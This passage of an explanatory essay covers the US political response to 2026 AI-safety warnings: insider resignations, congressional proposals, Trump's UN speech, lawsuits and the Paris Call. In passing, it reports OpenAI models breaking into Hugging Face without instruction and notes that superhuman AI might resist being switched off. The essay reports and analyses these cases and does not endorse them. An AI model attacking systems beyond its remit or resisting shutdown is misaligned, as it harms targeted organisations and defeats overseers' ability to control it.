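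Neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered much evidence. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had provided no "receipts", and Axios thought Congress should hear the warnings but conceded that they were too vague to check. Ball was dismayed that so few reporters asked where the claims came from, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. These criticisms are fair to the 10% figure, which is one person's judgement, but less fair to Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, since the head of alignment science would know.

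Critics who think that talk of doom is good for business had a weaker case than usual against Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its main product would be unlikely to raise the share price.

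### Why this warning spread when others had not

Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, several by people far more senior. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million in two days. Coxon's post got 142 million within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Views count how often X displayed a post, so they are weak evidence of how many people believed it.

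The first of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that people were already angry at AI companies over data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI models and use a great deal of electricity. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, were moving to pause or restrict construction. Coxon's readers were therefore more willing to think badly of the companies.

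The other explanation is an **availability cascade**, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The more often people see a claim, the more plausible they find it and the more they repeat it, so others see it more often too. A cascade can start by chance, for instance when a few popular accounts share a post early. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience.

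Both explanations are reasonable, but they leave out the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Most readers had to imagine what Sharma warned of, but by September they had read about AI models attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. Coxon also had public support from colleagues who still worked at Anthropic. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

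Axios gives another reason for the confusion, which it calls the "AI twilight zone". It imagines a mid-career manager who uses AI mainly to search for things and write better emails, and doesn't understand why people are so worked up about it. An Anthropic data scientist, meanwhile, works all day with models that the public won't see for weeks, and spends evenings discussing with friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. The manager is suspicious of whatever the companies tell him, because the claim that today's AI will change his life doesn't match his experience, and when they say future AI could be enormously powerful and dangerous, he wonders why they are racing to build it.

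These two people are invented, but surveys support the general picture, since the public expects slower progress than LEAP's experts or Anthropic's staff do. If Axios means that ordinary users are calm, it goes too far. Most Americans told pollsters that month that they were concerned about human survival, so many people who find AI only mildly useful must also find it frightening.

Axios thinks it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they are the first to see what is coming. Insiders do have better information about the next model. But by Axios' own account they also spend their days with people who share their fears, and the public can't check what they say. That is a good reason to make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, so that Congress doesn't have to choose between trusting insiders and ignoring them.

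### What members of Congress proposed

The warnings reached Congress while the House was in recess. Solender's Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) found that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action, but few had worked out what it should be. It quotes some of the most prominent members, as do eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

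| Politician | Description of the danger | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | "Extraordinary dangers" | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat | A "blind race to build a death machine first" | None in that remark |
| Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | AI agents that "go rogue" | Require a working "kill switch" |
| Representative Don Beyer, Democrat | Warnings that should persuade his colleagues to act | Broad regulation, quickly |
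| Senator Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | "Grave harm" | Slow down until there are mandatory safeguards and testing |
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | "Dangerous and frightening" | Guardrails against catastrophic risks |

Cruz is the surprise in this group because he has been one of the loudest advocates of beating China to advanced AI. He also heads the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work. On the television programme *The View*, he pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). A bill with his support would have a much better chance of passing than one from Sanders.

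Murphy and Lieu both used the language of the conflict story, but in Murphy's account the machine is deadly because of the people racing to build it. Lieu said that if humans can't turn off rogue systems, they might as well go to a South Pacific island and "wait for the apocalypse". His island resembles Noonan's beach, but Lieu thinks a law can prevent that outcome.

His bill, which he introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That is sensible for today's models, but it would not have done much about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its models at any time if it had noticed what they were doing. A shutdown switch would also be least reliable against superhuman AI, which might resist being switched off.

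Other members suggested new procedures. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, which could help because responsibility for AI is split among committees that rarely work together. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders had already arranged a bipartisan briefing.

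House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency legislation. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and said he would rather meet with the heads of AI companies. Moran took a middle position, asking for careful policymaking because "we need AI to flourish".

Some Democrats were unmoved too. One senior committee member told Solender, anonymously, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The member still supported a select committee, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn about AI.

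Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when existing laws were enough. They suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending money too fast. Existing law already makes it a crime to break into another company's computers, as happened here, but it did not require OpenAI to monitor its models or disclose the attack. Anyone who wants either requirement has a reason to support new legislation.

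On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and within hours Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Earlier in the year, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", partly because a company's rivals would carry on. That argument is much weaker, at least within the United States, if the rivals are willing to slow down too.

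OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training while they investigated the incidents. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

Trump largely dismissed the alarm. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and on 22 September he responded at greater length at the UN General Assembly.

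Trump began by telling the delegates that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A few days earlier he had asked his followers on social media to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Several outlets' versions of the speech have him saying that whoever wins super intelligence "wins", but Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript and noted that the versions differ in places.

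Trump said America was far ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) adds that he again called AI safety warnings a hoax. But he also said "we have to be careful", and that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary.

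Trump argued against the warnings by saying that the same people had predicted global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) explains that the 2018 UN report Trump seemed to have in mind said the world was about twelve years from passing an agreed limit on warming, not that everyone would die. Studies now expect the world to pass that limit within a few years. The people warning about AI in September were also a different group, and many of them had built it, including the heads of two of the leading companies.

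Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", could cause confusion. If it means every AI system, then a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI. Whether or not Trump intended it, this makes Sanders's proposal harder to explain. The name also suggests that superhuman AI already exists, which would mean it is too late to prevent it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said less than an hour earlier that "killer robots" must have no place in the future, and had called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. A new report by the UN's scientific panel on AI had just warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

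Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that neither speech was useful, because Guterres had turned AI into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a "nonissue". Hoffmann would rather discuss which mechanisms keep powerful systems under control. This is a bit hard on Guterres, whose request for pacing and safeguards was at least about mechanisms. Autonomous weapons are also real, although they are a different problem from superintelligence. Sinha similarly criticizes both the alarm and the hype, and counts roughly one such scare a year since the 2023 pause letter.

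President Alexander Stubb of Finland disagreed most directly with the idea of AI as a tidal wave. "We have a choice," he said, and listed competing, cooperating and slowing down as options, of which he preferred cooperating.

### One premise and three conclusions

Trump, Lieu and Sanders could all agree that superhuman AI is coming and still recommend opposing policies. Each recommendation depends on further premises, which politicians seldom state.

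| Conclusion | What else must be true | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | The winner gains a large, lasting advantage and can control what it has built | Trump |
| Prepare and regulate | Rules can change how superhuman AI turns out, and can take effect in time | Lieu |
| Stop | People can prevent anyone from building it, at a cost worth paying | Sanders |

The case for racing assumes that somebody will certainly build superhuman AI, but that who builds it is still undecided. The argument is weakest on control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control, and Hubinger had just said that his company has no plan for controlling one. Trump avoids this problem by calling the warnings a hoax, so his conclusion depends on the warnings being wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated.

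A person who accepts the warnings could still favour racing if a rival's victory would be bad enough. Suppose that with careful development, the United States has a 50% chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, while racing raises the chance to 80% and the risk to 20%. If a safe world led by the United States is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, racing is the better choice only when a safe world led by the rival is worth less than about 0.66. If racing raises the risk to 40%, that threshold falls to about 0.09, so the rival's world would have to be nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

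The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the likelihood that the rival would speed up in response. But it shows that the two sides need to argue about how much extra danger the race creates and how bad it would be to lose, and Trump addressed neither in his speech.

People who want to prepare for superhuman AI and regulate it don't have to take a position on whether it is inevitable. Even if it is, good rules might still determine whether it goes well, just as building codes save lives in earthquakes. But the rules need to work fast enough. Stan says Hinton told senators the week before Trump's speech that Congress has about a year to act. If Hinton is right, a committee that starts work in 2027 may be too late.

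A ban is different because proposing one means rejecting the belief that superhuman AI will arrive whatever people decide. Its supporters can still hold the weaker belief that superhuman AI is coming unless people stop it. "It's coming" can mean either, which is probably why so many people move from one meaning to the other without noticing. Coxon's warning makes sense only with the weaker meaning, since asking his colleagues to change anything would otherwise be pointless.

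An American ban would bind only companies in America. If Chinese companies carried on, the ban would change who builds superhuman AI first and perhaps delay it, but would not prevent it. Prevention would require an international agreement and some way to check that countries keep to it. Sanders's bill can't achieve this alone, and Amodei has long thought it unachievable. Beijing dismissed the American warnings that month, although a writer in the Communist Party's journal later expressed much the same fear.

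### Bills, lawsuits and declarations up to December

Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, presented their bill the day after Trump's speech. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the two as leading progressives, and a bill from progressives had almost no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is also stricter than the 2025 superintelligence statement, which would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied.

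The less ambitious bills did not get far either. In mid-September, the House had Lieu and Moran's bill and another that would set a national framework for advanced models. Senators from both parties were drafting one that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had not published it. eNCA judged that none was close to passing before members left to campaign. The federal government's main safeguard was a voluntary security review of new models, introduced in August. Industry observers doubted that it would have much force.

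In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators of AI models to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

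The requirement to prove an imminent risk in court is hard to reconcile with the warning that Anthropic's own researchers Hubinger and Marks gave in September about systems that nobody knows how to align. If nobody understands a system well enough to align it, a government lawyer will struggle to prove what it is about to do. Anthropic may sincerely support regulation and still have drafted a law that would burden it little.

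None of the federal bills seems to have become law by early December. The state disclosure laws already existed, and OpenAI's models could attack another company without crossing the laws' thresholds.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

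On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and cited the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

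The companies therefore faced one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for failing to stop. The two claims are compatible, since a court can order every company to stop without any agreement among them. But the antitrust case shows that a joint slowdown carries a legal risk unless the government permits or requires it. Companies can escape the race only by acting together, which competition law exists largely to prevent.

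Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be valuable because the Hugging Face attack showed how little outsiders learn unless a company chooses to tell them.

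Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't compel them to, and Trump had already rejected global control in September.

### How much of this the warning caused

Coxon's resignation clearly caused a burst of attention. Luna demanded a special session the next day, and members of both parties referred to the warnings by name. A policy that he caused is much harder to find. The warning made people listen to existing proposals. Lieu already had his bill, and Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres.

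The break-in at Hugging Face probably had a larger effect on the content of the debate. Marks cited such attacks as evidence, Lieu talked about rogue agents, and the head of Hugging Face was due to speak to the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei. Lichtenberg says AI company employees wrote their July letter about a slowdown after the incident. The voluntary federal review began within weeks of it, though that could be a coincidence.

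The midterm elections on 3 November gave members of Congress a reason to speak about a subject that frightened voters, but left almost no time to legislate. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Many Democrats talked of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. That may have been realistic, but it also let them promise action without agreeing on a bill, and they were divided between Sanders's ban and much narrower measures.

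Anger over data centres best explains the Republican leaders' response. Johnson planned a vote on one AI-related bill before the recess, and it dealt only with data centres, while members of his own party were calling for a special session on the future of the country. Voters could see the data centres and worried about the effect on their electricity bills.
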